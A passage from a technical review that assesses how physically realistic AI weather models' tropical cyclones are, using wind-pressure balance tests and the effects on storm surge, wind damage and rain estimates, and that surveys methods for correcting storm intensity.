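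The number of storms counted as balanced also depends on the tolerance. In the example, the gradient wind is 14 percent below the forecast wind, so the storm would fail with a 10 percent tolerance and pass with a 20 percent tolerance. The comparison with ERA5 is therefore more informative than the number of failures alone. Weng and Gori conclude from this comparison that the AI storms "may not be physically realistic in many cases".

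### The same test on FourCastNet

As part of their storm-removal experiment, Sun et al. ran a closely related test that shows in more detail where the balance fails. They tested all 20 of their Category 5 storms on the 500 hPa surface, which is between 5 and 6 km up. A cyclone can lean, so its centre at that height may not be directly above its centre at the surface. They therefore placed the centre at the lowest point of the 500 hPa surface, averaged the circling wind at each distance from it, and compared that average with the gradient wind.

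In ERA5, wind and pressure agreed at every distance from the centre. Sun et al. attribute this to the physics-based model behind ERA5, whose output is adjusted only slightly to fit observations. In FourCastNet's forecasts, wind and pressure did not agree within about 200 km of the centre. The mismatch was greatest when the storm was already strong at the start of the forecast.

The peak gradient wind was about as strong as the peak wind, but it was too far from the centre, so the pressure field matched a storm with a wider core than the one in the wind field. The Rice study found that the AI storms' winds already peak too far out. If Pangu-Weather and Aurora behave like FourCastNet, their pressure fields may be wider still, and moving only the winds inwards would make the mismatch worse.

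The networks trained without strong storms were as well balanced overall as the fully trained ones, so imbalance doesn't explain why they failed on Category 5 storms. The fully trained networks seemed slightly better balanced when forecasts began from weaker storms, but the difference was within the uncertainty.

Imbalance could still contribute to errors that all the networks share. Even the fully trained networks made the storms somewhat too weak, and the experiment can't show whether balanced fields would have helped.

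Sun et al. think that adding a penalty for imbalance to the training score might teach a network the relation between wind and pressure, but they warn that it could worsen other aspects of the forecast, including the parts of the wind that are properly out of balance. They also doubt that it would improve forecasts of unprecedented storms. In a plain-language article about the study, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues are more emphatic, calling physics-informed AI "a mathematical necessity". The experiment better supports the paper's more cautious view, because it did not test a network with the balance built in.

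### Storms that look consistent

Other researchers have judged the same AI models more favorably. Sahu and colleagues found that lower central pressures went with stronger winds in all four of the AI models they compared, as they do in nature. The surface pressure also matched the heights of the pressure surfaces above. Storm cores were about 3 to 4°C warmer than their surroundings in ERA5 and 2 to 3°C warmer in the AI models. The AI storms also had weaker winds, which is physically consistent with their weaker warm cores. *Does AI Learn Physics?* (Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana, 2026) repeats the conclusion that the models keep different physical fields consistent.

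Chalumeau and colleagues found a similar result for three newer models, GenCast, FGN and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3. The link between wind and pressure in the models' storms was realistic, even though the storms' strengths were biased. They caution that this doesn't show the models have learned a physical mechanism.

These findings seem to contradict the Rice result, but they come from a weaker test. Comparing a storm's peak wind with its central pressure uses two numbers, while gradient wind balance has to hold at every distance from the centre. The two tests are related, because adding up the balance from the centre to the storm's edge gives the central pressure deficit, the difference between the pressure outside the storm and at its centre:

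$$\Delta P = \int_0^{r_0} \rho\left(\frac{V^2}{r} + fV\right)dr.$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the air and $r_0$ is the storm's outer edge. Chavas, Reed and Knaff (2017), in *Physical understanding of the tropical cyclone wind-pressure relationship*, tested this formula on storms from two physics-based climate simulations, one of an ocean-covered planet and one of a realistic Earth. They used winds near the surface, where friction slows the air, so they first had to raise the wind speeds by 15 percent in the first simulation and 11 percent in the second. The formula then explained 97 and 94 percent of the variation in the pressure deficit, respectively.

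The formula also shows that a plot of peak wind against central pressure can miss a difference in core size. For example, suppose two simplified storms (modified Rankine vortices) at 20° latitude both have a peak wind of 50 metres per second, and the wind farther out falls in inverse proportion to the square root of distance from the centre. The peak is 30 km from the centre in one storm and 60 km in the other. With an air density of 1.1 kg per cubic metre and an outer edge at 500 km, the pressure deficit is about 45 hPa in both. Pressure changes more gradually near the centre of the storm with the wider core, but it does so over a longer distance.

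A storm with the narrow storm's wind field and the wide storm's pressure field would have an ordinary peak wind and an ordinary central pressure, so it would pass the test that Sahu and colleagues used. But 30 km from the centre, its wind would be 50 metres per second, while its pressure slope would support only 25. FourCastNet's storms had a mismatch of this kind, though not necessarily this large.

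Averaging can also hide a mismatch. Sahu and colleagues combined the storms in each ocean basin into one average storm before examining its structure, so errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. Their evidence on the overall relation between strength, warmth and inflow is good, but it doesn't show whether the winds and pressures are consistent near the centre of an individual storm.

The evidence from Typhoon Khanun shows a similar split. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* reports that Pangu-Weather reproduced the warm core and the relation between temperature and height, but had limited ability to reproduce the relation between height and horizontal wind. The paper discusses wind in terms of geostrophic balance, so that discussion is more relevant to the flow around the typhoon than to the core.

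### Noise in the height field

Small random errors in the heights can make a forecast look unbalanced even if its broad pressure pattern is right. A balance test uses the slope of the height field, which researchers calculate from the difference in height between neighbouring grid points. An independent error of 1 metre in each height would be too small to notice on a weather map. At 55° latitude, on a grid with 2.5 km spacing, it gives the geostrophic wind a typical error of 23 metres per second in each direction. On a 28 km grid, the wind error is about 2 metres per second because the same height error is divided by a longer distance.

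Storm Ciarán provided an early example in 2023. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* compared forecasts of the storm from four AI models, including Pangu-Weather. Their central pressures were between 951 and 955 hPa, close to the 954 hPa in ECMWF's analysis, but their strongest surface winds were only 25 to 26 metres per second, compared with 30 in ERA5 and 34 in ECMWF's analysis. With accurate pressures but weak winds, the forecasts looked like they were out of balance, so the researchers calculated the gradient winds.

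The AI models' height fields were unrealistically rough at the smallest scales. After smoothing, the gradient winds looked plausible, and the strongest were not clearly different from those of the physics-based models. The differences between the full wind and the gradient wind were also similar in size and pattern for both types of model. The researchers therefore thought the weak winds probably came from errors in the slope and curvature of the height field. If a model gets the total fall in pressure right but spreads it too evenly, its winds will be too weak but still in balance with the pressure.

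Poly, a mid-latitude storm like Ciarán, hit the Netherlands in July 2023. In *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026) used Poly to test Bris, a Norwegian AI model with a 2.5 km grid over northern Europe. They compared Bris with MEPS, a physics-based model on the same grid, and with the analyses used as training data. Because no real storm is in perfect balance, they wanted to find out whether Bris departed from balance more than MEPS and the analyses did.

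Geostrophic balance nearly held away from the storm's centre, as expected. The physics-based model and the analyses agreed closely, but Bris departed further from balance, and its departures grew as the forecast went on. The researchers traced them to fine-scale noise in Bris's fields. Most of the excess disappeared when they replaced each value with the average over a square of 13 by 13 cells, about 32 km across. That width is close to the spacing of the 31 km grid on which Bris had trained with 43 years of weather data. It had trained with only 3.3 years of data at 2.5 km.

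Pasquini and colleagues don't know what causes the noise. They suspect the model's design, which combines a fine regional grid with a coarse global one, and they know of no inconsistencies as large in similar models with coarser grids. The result is therefore more a reason for caution about the method than evidence against Pangu-Weather or Aurora.

### When a storm is too balanced

Near Poly's centre, Pasquini and colleagues found the opposite problem, that the wind in Bris matched the gradient wind too closely. They fitted a smooth surface to the heights within 125 km of the centre to remove the noise, then calculated the gradient wind at the 850 hPa level, about 1.5 km up. The wind differed from the gradient wind by up to about 15 metres per second in the physics-based forecast and the analysis, but mostly by no more than 5 in Bris.

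Much of the difference in the physics-based fields was real, because Poly's eastward motion strengthened the wind on its southern side and weakened it on its northern side. Bris reproduced this pattern too weakly. Its average wind and gradient wind also weakened together at longer forecast times, so the storm stayed balanced but became less like the real one. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that Bris reproduces the atmosphere's balanced state much better than departures from it. They advise against using Bris to study how a storm develops, because those departures drive changes in the storm.

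Another test compared horizontal and vertical motion. Where air flows together from the sides, it has to go up or down. In the physics-based forecast and the analysis, the two matched. In Bris, they matched moderately well over large areas but not at all at small scales, where the horizontal flow was too erratic. This test would be difficult to run on Pangu-Weather because vertical velocity is not one of its variables.

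The loss of real imbalance also complicates global comparisons. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) examined Pangu-Weather's forecasts outside the tropics. Both the geostrophic wind and the departures from it were weaker than in ERA5 and weakened further as the forecast went on. According to the paper, the wind and height fields became increasingly inconsistent with each other.

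More recent work suggests that blurring may account for a good deal of such differences. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) tested Aurora, GraphCast and another AI model, ArchesWeather. Aurora and GraphCast were slightly closer to geostrophic balance than full-resolution ERA5 at most heights, and ArchesWeather was much closer. But AI models lack fine detail, and departures from balance tend to occur at fine scales. When the researchers smoothed ERA5 to match each model's level of detail, most of the differences disappeared.

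They also decoded forecasts from intermediate layers of each network. The large-scale patterns were already near balance in the earliest layers, so the networks don't seem to add balance as a late correction. This suggests that Aurora handles the broad flow well, which fits its good storm tracks. It is also consistent with the Rice result, because geostrophic balance doesn't apply in the core of a tropical cyclone.

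### Strengthening a hurricane from inside the network

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, altered GraphCast's internal representation of a hurricane. If the network had learned wind and pressure as separate patterns, this change might affect one without the other.

GraphCast represents the atmosphere internally at 40,962 points around the globe, with 512 numbers at each. These numbers are hard to interpret individually, so MacMillan and Ouellette trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the 512 numbers at each point as a combination of at most 32 patterns from a list of 4,096. One of these patterns was active mainly where there were tropical cyclones. As a storm detector, it scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, while the best single number of the original 512 scored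 0.01.

They then ran a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida (2021) several times, changing the strength of this pattern at every step by an amount that ranged across the runs from 50 percent weaker to 50 percent stronger. A stronger pattern produced a storm with faster winds and lower pressure on roughly the same path, while a weaker pattern produced slower winds and higher pressure. For intermediate changes, the wind around the centre stayed close to the gradient wind they calculated from the heights. With the largest increase, the storm grew without limit and became unphysical. The other cyclones they tried responded similarly.

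This is the best evidence that an AI model can keep wind and pressure consistent near the centre of a hurricane. GraphCast apparently represents a hurricane's strength more as a single feature than as separate settings for wind and pressure. But the later layers of the network might instead have corrected an inconsistent change, a possibility MacMillan and Ouellette leave open. They also show the force balance for only one hurricane, so the experiment doesn't establish how often GraphCast's storms are balanced.

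GraphCast and FourCastNet may simply differ in how well their winds and pressures agree. GraphCast predicts 227 values at each location, covering 37 levels of the atmosphere, while the FourCastNet that Sun et al. trained predicts only 20, so it has less information about the vertical structure of a storm's pressure field. Pangu-Weather predicts 69. Running the same balance test on all three models, with the same storms, would show whether the number of variables affects the result.

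### Telling noise, unsteadiness and error apart

Noise is the easiest explanation to check, by smoothing the heights slightly and repeating the test. If the departures disappear, as they largely did for Bris, noise was the cause. Noise is unlikely to explain the Rice result, however, because the pressure slope near a hurricane's centre is so steep. In the example at 50 km, on a 28 km grid, a random height error of 1 metre changes the gradient wind by only about 0.1 metres per second. Lowering that wind from 50 to 43 metres per second would take errors of around 50 metres, and averaging around a ring would reduce the effect of even those.

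Rapid change in the real hurricanes is also a poor explanation for the gap between the AI storms and ERA5. ERA5 represents the same hurricanes, so it should contain the same changes, and the Bris results suggest that an AI model would understate them. Researchers can also compare successive forecast times. A real imbalance above the boundary layer should adjust within minutes or hours, so an average departure of 7 metres per second that persists from one six-hourly map to the next is almost certainly an error.

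Blurring is harder to rule out, because it can break the balance by itself. The centrifugal force depends on the square of the wind, so the average of several balanced storms is not balanced. In the earlier example of a storm whose true centre is 15 km from the predicted one in an unknown direction, the average wind peaked at about 40 metres per second, 42 km from the predicted centre. The average height field at that distance would balance a wind of 43 metres per second, so the average wind is about 7 percent too weak.

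To test whether blurring explains the AI storms' failures, researchers can smooth ERA5 to the AI model's level of detail, as the 2026 study did for geostrophic balance, and then run the gradient wind test on both. If the smoothed ERA5 storms fail as often as the AI storms, blurring is enough to explain the failures. If the smoothed storms still pass more often, the AI model's output contains an additional error.

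Uncertainty about a storm's position makes the average wind too weak for the average pressure slope, except very close to the centre. FourCastNet's pressure cores were too wide for its winds, which implies that the winds near the eyewall were too strong for the pressure slope. Equal blurring of both fields can't produce that mismatch. The network may have blurred the heights more than the winds, or it may not have learned the relation between them properly.

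The result can also depend on how the researcher calculates the slope. Garcia-Franco and Schwendike compared two ways of fitting a smooth curve to the same aircraft data, a polynomial and a function made of separate pieces. The choice changed the size of the imbalance and sometimes its direction, and winds exceeded the gradient wind far more often with the polynomial. Using the same type of curve for ERA5 and the AI models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a curve may fit a broad, smooth storm better than a sharply peaked one. An imbalance is therefore more convincing if it also appears with a different type of curve and at a slightly different height.

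Sorting the Rice storms by forecast time would help locate the error. A forecast that starts from ERA5 begins with a nearly balanced storm, so any large mismatch has to develop afterwards. If it appears within the first six hours, the network is failing at a single step, whereas a gradual buildup over several days would make repeated blurring a more likely cause.

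## Using AI storms to estimate surge, wind damage and rain

Weng and Gori ran their benchmark with hazard and risk assessment in mind. Risk analysts want to know how often a flood or wind of a given severity will strike a place over many decades. The historical record is too short to show this, so they use synthetic storms, which are simulated storms that never occurred.

### Why the record is too short

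About 90 tropical cyclones form each year, and only about 20 reach land (Jing, Gao and colleagues, 2024, *TC-GEN*). Any one town sees few of them, and fairly complete worldwide records start in the 1980s (Heinrich, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues, 2026, *Hurricanes that haven't happened, yet*). People in Galveston, Texas, thought their bay was safe from hurricanes until one killed at least 8,000 people there in 1900.

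Analysts express rarity as a return period, the average time between events at least as severe as a chosen level. If $N$ such events occur in $T$ years, the return period is $T/N$. A 100-year flood has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, so the chance that a 43-year record contains none at all is

$$0.99^{43} \approx 0.65.$$

About two-thirds of towns would have no example of the flood their sea wall has to stop. A 10,000-year set of synthetic storms should contain about 100 such floods.

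Several older methods produce such sets. STORM, a statistical model, resamples 38 years of best tracks into 10,000 years of new ones. A model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) scatters weak vortices at random, moves them with the large-scale winds and calculates their strength with simplified physics. More than 99 percent of the vortices die out. Storms in these two models can't change the weather around them. They can in a physics-based global model, but simulating thousands of years with one takes too much computing.

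### TC-GEN, built on Pangu-Weather

TC-GEN was an early attempt to use a fast AI model instead. It makes North Atlantic storms as follows:

1. A statistical model chooses how many storms form, and when and where.
2. An algorithm builds each newborn storm by randomly mixing 500 patterns, which it derives from 690 real storms as they appeared in ERA5 when they formed.
3. A technique from photo editing blends the new storm into an ERA5 weather map without a visible seam.
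4. Pangu-Weather runs forward for 15 days in six-hour steps.
5. A second neural network adjusts the peak wind and central pressure towards best-track values.
6. The researchers measure the storm's outer size from the simulated winds.

Landfall rates along the US and Mexican coasts correlated with historical rates at about 0.8, matching two older methods. The storms' median outer size was within 20 km of ERA5's, but their sizes varied too little. The radius of 12-metre-per-second winds had a standard deviation of 74 km, compared with 130 km in ERA5, so the set probably has too few of the very large storms that push water onto long stretches of coast.

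The wind adjustment also gave too many storms landfall winds above 75 knots (39 metres per second). Jing and colleagues suspected that it keeps decaying storms too strong, and warned that the detailed surface winds are probably unrealistic. About a year later, the Rice study reached a similar conclusion about Pangu-Weather's storm cores.

TC-GEN gave poor results when it started from the American analysis instead of ERA5. Jing and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch with Pangu-Weather's training data. The mismatch can't fully explain the poor results, because DeMaria and colleagues got good tracks for real storms from Pangu-Weather with an American analysis. Inserting an artificial storm may make the model more sensitive to its input.

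### SPIN, which takes only the tracks from AI

*SPIN (v1.0)* (Gao and Xi, August 2026) takes a different approach, using one model to generate storms and another to calculate their intensity. Gao and Xi run NeuralGCM, the part-physical, part-neural model, 14 times for each year from 1980 to 2022, with observed sea temperatures. Storms form in these simulations without any inserted vortex, and a tracker finds about 52,000 of them worldwide. A separate physical model called FAST then calculates each storm's maximum wind from the surrounding conditions by solving two linked equations. The method never uses NeuralGCM's own core winds as a storm's intensity, which is sensible because the grid cells are about 155 km wide.

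FAST starts each storm from a partly random wind, so Gao and Xi run it ten times per track and count the result as 6,020 years. The tracks themselves cover only 602 years, and all the runs use the same 43 years of sea temperatures. The 6,020 years therefore contain less information about where rare storms strike than their number suggests.

SPIN's landfall frequencies are close to the observed ones, particularly on the US Gulf and Atlantic coasts and in China. This is better evidence of realism than its storm counts, because Gao and Xi tuned the tracker to match the observed count in each ocean basin. Return periods for landfall winds are of the right order of magnitude in most regions. They are too short in parts of China and the eastern United States, which overstates the hazard, and too long in the Philippines, Australia, Madagascar and around the Bay of Bengal.

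SPIN replaces the AI winds with a physical calculation, but it still produces fewer very intense storms worldwide than actually occur. Its rate of rapid intensification was 6 to 11 percent, compared with 23 to 33 percent in the observations.

SPIN has one clear advantage over many older methods, which is that it produces more realistic clusters of simultaneous storms. Those older methods give only the month in which a storm forms, so analysts pick a random day, which makes large clusters too common. SPIN's storms form in response to changing weather, and its cluster sizes are about right. Clusters matter because a second storm can hit a town before the town has repaired the damage from the first.

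### From wind and pressure to surge

A storm surge is the rise in sea level that a storm causes on top of the tide. A surge model calculates it from maps of wind and surface pressure at successive times by solving the equations of water motion over the real seabed and coastline. A run detailed enough to show individual neighbourhoods can take several hours, according to AIhub's *How AI can improve storm surge forecasts to help save lives* (2025).

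Low pressure lifts the sea by about 1 cm for each hPa. Wind usually does more in shallow water. It drags on the surface with a stress

$$\tau = \rho_a C_D V^2,$$

where $\rho_a$ is the density of air, $V$ is the wind speed and $C_D$ is a drag coefficient, around 0.002 in strong winds. If the wind blows steadily towards a shore, the water piles up until its surface has the slope

$$\frac{d\eta}{dx} = \frac{\tau}{\rho_w g h},$$

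where $\eta$ is the height of the water surface, $\rho_w$ is the density of the water, $h$ is its depth and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A wind of 50 metres per second over water 10 metres deep gives a slope of about 6 cm per kilometre, or 3 metres over 50 km. At 43 metres per second, the peak wind of the blurred storm in the earlier double-penalty example, the stress is 26 percent lower and the rise is only 2.2 metres.

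The blurred storm's core is also wider, which has the opposite effect. Suppose the real storm has a peak wind of 50 metres per second 30 km from the centre, and the AI storm has a peak of 43 at 45 km. Suppose also that beyond the peak, the wind in both storms is inversely proportional to the square root of distance from the centre. The table gives the winds in metres per second, with the error in stress in brackets. The last column shows the effect of raising every wind in the AI storm by 16 percent to correct the peak.

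| Distance from centre | Real storm | AI storm | AI storm, winds raised 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 50 | 29 (−67%) | 33 (−56%) |
| 45 km | 41 | 43 (+11%) | 50 (+50%) |
| 60 km | 35 | 37 (+11%) | 43 (+50%) |
| 100 km | 27 | 29 (+11%) | 34 (+50%) |

A harbour 30 km from the centre gets far too little surge from the AI storm, while a bay 60 km away gets slightly too much. The error for a whole coast depends on where the shallow water is. Correcting only the peak wind makes the surge error worse for most of this coast. Even if the outer winds had been exactly right, raising them by 16 percent would put 35 percent too much stress on the water there.

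Typhoon Faxai, a small, violent storm that hit Tokyo Bay in 2019, shows how large the error can be. In *Physics-based data augmentation to enhance deep learning performance*, Iwamoto and Takagawa (2026) used a neural network that turns a simple circular storm into a realistic wind and pressure map. They trained it on 44 storms from a 5 km Japanese reanalysis that contains few compact storms. The network made Faxai's winds much too weak, so the surge was up to half a metre too low at Yokosuka. On simulated compact storms, it also made the core too wide. After further training on artificial compact storms, it reproduced the early surge peaks much better.

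This network is not a weather model, and its storms were both too weak and too wide, so the effects of the two errors can't be separated in this case. In Faxai the weakness evidently had the larger effect. The simple circular storm had about the right strength, yet at Tokyo it produced a drop in sea level of nearly half a metre, whereas the real surge peaked at 1 metre. The circular storm didn't include the effect of land on the wind, so getting the peak wind and radius right isn't always enough to reproduce the surge.

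The mismatch between wind and pressure creates a different problem, because many surge studies calculate the wind from the storm's position, pressure and size instead of using a model's wind map. For a balanced storm, the two methods should give roughly the same wind. In the earlier example of an unbalanced storm, the wind map had 50 metres per second at a point where the pressure field could support only 25. The stress calculated there from the wind map would be four times the stress calculated from the pressure.

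### Wind damage

For wind damage, analysts use a fragility curve, which gives the probability that a structure fails at each wind speed. John, Balaguru and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing uncertainty in synthetic tropical cyclone hazard models*, apply such curves to US energy infrastructure. As an invented example, suppose that half of a certain type of roof fails at 60 metres per second and that the curve is

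$$P(V) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(V/60)}{0.15}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 50 metres per second, 11 percent of the roofs fail. At 43, about 1 percent do. A wind error of 14 percent therefore removes almost nine-tenths of the failures. The wider core can't make up for this, because hardly any roofs of this type fail at the 37 metres per second that it brings to places farther out. Damage estimates for sturdy buildings thus depend even more on the peak wind than surge estimates do.

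Expected annual damage is the sum of each storm's damage multiplied by its yearly probability. Avantika Gori, Ning Lin, Daniel Chavas and others calculated it for US counties in *Sensitivity of tropical cyclone risk across the US* (2025), using synthetic storms and physics-based models of wind, surge and rain. Estimates that left out surge and rain were much lower. By the end of the century, under an intermediate emissions scenario, changes in the storms alone raised expected damage by roughly 160 percent. Growth in population and wealth had about the same effect, and the storm changes and growth together raised it by 633 percent. These figures reflect changes in the whole population of storms, so they don't measure how much damage a wider core would add, but they do show that moderate-looking biases in a storm set could badly distort a loss estimate.

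### Rain

Pangu-Weather doesn't predict rain, so an analyst has to calculate it from the storm's winds and humidity. Air spirals inward near the surface and rises around the core, where its water vapour condenses. If air with 18 grams of vapour per kilogram rises at 0.3 metres per second, it can supply about 21 mm of rain an hour. If the predicted winds are too weak, they draw in less air, and if the predicted core is too wide, the calculation puts the heaviest rain too far from the centre.

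Total rainfall at any one place also depends on how long the rain lasts. A rain area 200 km across takes 10 hours to pass at 20 km per hour and 20 hours at half that speed. The realistic forward speeds that Weng and Gori found are therefore useful for estimating rainfall, even when the storm's core is poorly modeled.

Rain can greatly affect flooding near the coast. In simulations of the Cape Fear River in North Carolina, leaving it out made the 100-year flood too shallow across 28 percent of the floodplain. The rainfall rate and the delay between the rain and the highest storm tide best predicted how much rain and storm tide worsened each other's effects. An AI storm would need a realistic rain pattern as well as a realistic path to get that delay right.

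### The storm sets that analysts already use

The existing synthetic storms that AI storms compete with are also imperfect. Romero, Appendini and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of synthetic tropical cyclones in the North Atlantic Basin*, compared four families of synthetic storms with best tracks and found regional patterns of bias. They describe a "validation paradox" in which analysts need synthetic storms because local records are short, but can't use such short records to check whether the synthetic storms are right locally. To have enough real storms in each cell, they used cells 5° across, about 550 km, which is far too coarse to check the hazard for one town.

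Heinrich and colleagues compared STORM, one of those four families, and two other sets with the record in six ocean basins, testing the mean, spread and shape of several storm properties. Depending on the property, between 50 and 89 percent of the combinations of set and basin passed at least two of the four tests, including cases in which the set's values were too low. John and colleagues gave three synthetic storm models the same ERA5 data. The models broadly agreed, but their storms still differed, so part of the uncertainty comes from model design. A new AI method could be useful despite some bias if analysts know the size and direction of that bias.

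### What the Rice results support

The Rice results give good support for using Pangu-Weather and Aurora to study where storms go, how fast they move and how far their weaker winds extend. They also partly support estimates of the landfall rate on a coast, which is the number of storms that form each year multiplied by the share that reach it. Weng and Gori simulated past storms, so they mainly tested the share. TC-GEN needs a separate model for how many storms form each year.

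A model that produces good paths for real storms may produce less realistic ones for synthetic storms. SPIN's storms move too little in six hours and last 5.7 days on average, compared with 4.9 in the observations. They come from a different model than Aurora, on a much coarser grid, but a set of Aurora storms would need the same check. Surge also depends on the angle at which a storm crosses the coast, which a map of track density doesn't show. A study of surge in the US north-east had to correct this angle in its synthetic storms.

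Peak wind, central pressure and core size need correction before anyone uses them to estimate surge or damage. The rarest storms need the most caution because they dominate estimates for long return periods, and Sun et al. found that a network may fail to produce storms stronger than those in its training data. Simulating another 10,000 years wouldn't solve this problem.

An analyst could keep the reliable parts of an AI storm, its path and outer size, and rebuild the core with a physics-based wind model. Gori, Lin and colleagues took a similar approach to past storms in an earlier study, *North Atlantic tropical cyclone size and storm surge reconstructions from 1950-present* (2023). They took only the outer size of each storm from ERA5 and used a physics-based wind model to calculate the radius of maximum wind. Combined with the recorded tracks and intensities, these sizes reproduced observed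 peak storm tides well.

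## Correcting the errors and testing newer models

Rice University reported that Gori advises forecasters to adjust for a model's known biases. The adjustment can be a formula that raises the predicted peak wind. Some researchers have gone further by using a second network to represent the storm in finer detail or by adding best tracks to the model's training data.

### Correcting a storm's strength statistically

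ERA5 represents central pressure somewhat better than peak wind, so one simple correction ignores an AI model's predicted wind and calculates a new one from its pressure. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Google DeepMind researchers did this for their earlier model GenCast. They fitted a standard formula to historical storms in ERA5 and IBTrACS:

$$V = 6.70\,(1010 - p)^{0.644}$$

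Here $V$ is the maximum sustained wind in knots and $p$ is the central pressure in hPa. For a storm of 950 hPa, the formula gives a wind of about 94 knots (48 metres per second). Using it made GenCast's intensity forecasts substantially more accurate, but errors in the predicted pressure carry over to the wind. If GenCast predicts 970 hPa for the same storm, the formula gives only 72 knots. It also gives the same wind for every storm with the same pressure, whatever the storm's size.

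Gomez and colleagues used more of the forecast in their 2025 study, which corrected Pangu-Weather and a version of FourCastNet. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Run the AI model and cut out a large box around the storm's starting position.
2. Blank out everything farther away than the storm is likely to have travelled, so that a second cyclone in the box doesn't affect the result.
3. Summarize the remaining area in six numbers, including the strongest wind and the lowest pressure.
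4. Add the forecast time and the storm's observed wind and pressure at the start.
5. Train a statistical model to turn these nine numbers into the change in wind and pressure since the start, with best tracks as the truth.

The researchers trained the correction on storms from 2013 to 2017 and tested it on storms from 2020. For Pangu-Weather, a small neural network had a normalized error of 0.45, compared with 0.65 for a linear formula. Networks that used the full maps instead of the six numbers did worse than the small one. One of them had an error of 0.12 on its training storms but 0.63 on the validation storms, a sign that it had largely memorized the training set. Five years of cyclones is apparently too little data for such a network.

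Corrections based on the AI forecasts also beat corrections based only on the weather at the start of the forecast, so the forecasts add information about how a storm will change.

The correction works less well at long range. For Severe Tropical Cyclone Claudia, which formed near Australia in January 2020, the small network's five-day forecasts were too weak at the storm's peak, and even their uncertainty range didn't include the observed wind. Minimizing average error favors less extreme forecasts, both in the correction and in the weather model it corrects.

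Gomez and colleagues note that a correction learned from ERA5 becomes less reliable on storms from an AI model, because the two sets have different errors. Their own method avoids this by training on AI forecasts, but it needs an observed starting wind, which a synthetic storm doesn't have.

The main drawback of these methods for hazard work is that they correct only one or two numbers. If a correction raises the peak wind from 40 to 60 metres per second, the wind map still peaks at 40, and a surge model that uses the map will calculate too little surge. Scaling up the whole map doesn't fix this, because it makes the outer winds too strong, as in the earlier surge example.

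### Adding finer detail with a second model

Another approach keeps the AI model's track and reconstructs the storm on a finer grid. Gori worked on an early version. Gomez and colleagues point out that such methods have needed detailed wind analyses of real storms, which exist only for some ocean basins. Three newer systems take their fine detail from physics-based models instead.

In *FuXi-TC*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) used forecasts from the global AI model FuXi to drive WRF, a physics-based regional model, and then trained a diffusion network on the results. A diffusion network starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a realistic field remains. It is designed to produce one plausible storm instead of the average of many, so its output should be less blurred. For 21 storms from 2024, FuXi-TC's five-day intensity forecasts had much smaller errors than FuXi's and were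 about as good as those of ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. FuXi-TC produced them in seconds, over a thousand times faster than WRF.

In *3DTCR*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reconstructed storms in three dimensions. They ran WRF on a 3 km grid in boxes about 1,000 km wide, centred on the recorded positions of western North Pacific storms. They first trained a network to turn ERA5's version of each storm into WRF's version, then adapted it to FuXi's forecasts, lining up the two storm centres in every training pair. This alignment removes much of the double penalty, because the network no longer has to account for position errors.

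Across 2,242 forecasts from 2024, the method reduced the error in maximum wind by 36.5 percent compared with FuXi and by 8.9 percent compared with ECMWF's high-resolution model. FuXi's winds had been 17 metres per second too weak on average. Liu and colleagues report a percentage improvement that implies a remaining bias of about 7 metres per second. Most of that probably comes from the training targets, since the WRF storms were almost 5 metres per second too weak.

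The reconstructed winds also look more like a real storm's. In Super Typhoon Kong-rey, the reconstruction had a sharper boundary between the eye and eyewall, with air flowing inward near the surface and outward at the top. A five-day reconstruction took about three minutes on one graphics processor, while WRF took about 12 hours on 32 processor cores to simulate the same moving box.

But the reconstruction can't correct the track. It also doesn't feed back into FuXi, so if a more compact core would have made the storm strengthen faster, the later forecast doesn't reflect that. Strong wind gradients also remain partly smoothed at longer forecast times.

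In *DaYu-TC*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a finer model that does feed its own storm forecast into the next step. Its global network has a 0.25° grid, and its regional network covers the western North Pacific at 0.1° (about 11 km). At each six-hour step, the regional network combines its own two previous states with the latest global forecast. It was trained to reproduce ECMWF's operational analyses, and both networks had extra training that emphasized strong winds and low pressures.

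On 16 storms from 2023, the regional network reduced the error in maximum wind by 22 to 33 percent, depending on the forecast time, and improved the wind forecasts for every storm. The full system had smaller pressure errors than ECMWF's high-resolution model throughout the five days, but its wind errors were clearly smaller only from the second day to the fourth.

Hou and colleagues also connected the regional network to Pangu-Weather without retraining it. This reduced Pangu-Weather's wind error by 24 percent and its pressure error by 33 percent, so researchers could try the same correction on Pangu-Weather storms like those in the Rice study. However, the correction is far from complete. Three days into a forecast of Typhoon Bolaven, Pangu-Weather's peak wind was 54 metres per second too low, and the regional network only reduced the shortfall to 39 metres per second.

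### Training on best tracks: WeatherNext Cyclones

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, published in *Nature* on 6 August 2026, changes what the model learns instead of repairing its output. The model, WeatherNext Cyclones (WN-C), comes from Google DeepMind, and the research team included NHC forecasters.

The training data combine global weather maps with storm records. The maps come from ERA5 for 1979 to 2018 and from ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 onwards. The storm records come from IBTrACS and cover nearly 5,000 storms over 45 years. The maps take up about 20 terabytes and the storm records only about 10 megabytes, so the researchers had to find a way for the smaller dataset to influence the training.

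They did this by turning each storm record into extra maps. One map shows how likely it is that a cyclone's centre lies at each point. For a storm whose centre is $d$ km away, its value is

$$E = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2 \times 120^2}\right),$$

which is 1 at the centre and about 0.6 at a distance of 120 km. The other maps contain the storm's properties: its maximum wind, central pressure, radius of maximum wind, and the farthest reach of winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots in each of four quadrants. Each property map has the same value everywhere within 120 km of the centre, and the training ignores it elsewhere. If the best track gives a storm 130 knots, the target is 130 knots across the whole disc, even though no cell of the ordinary wind map may come close to that.

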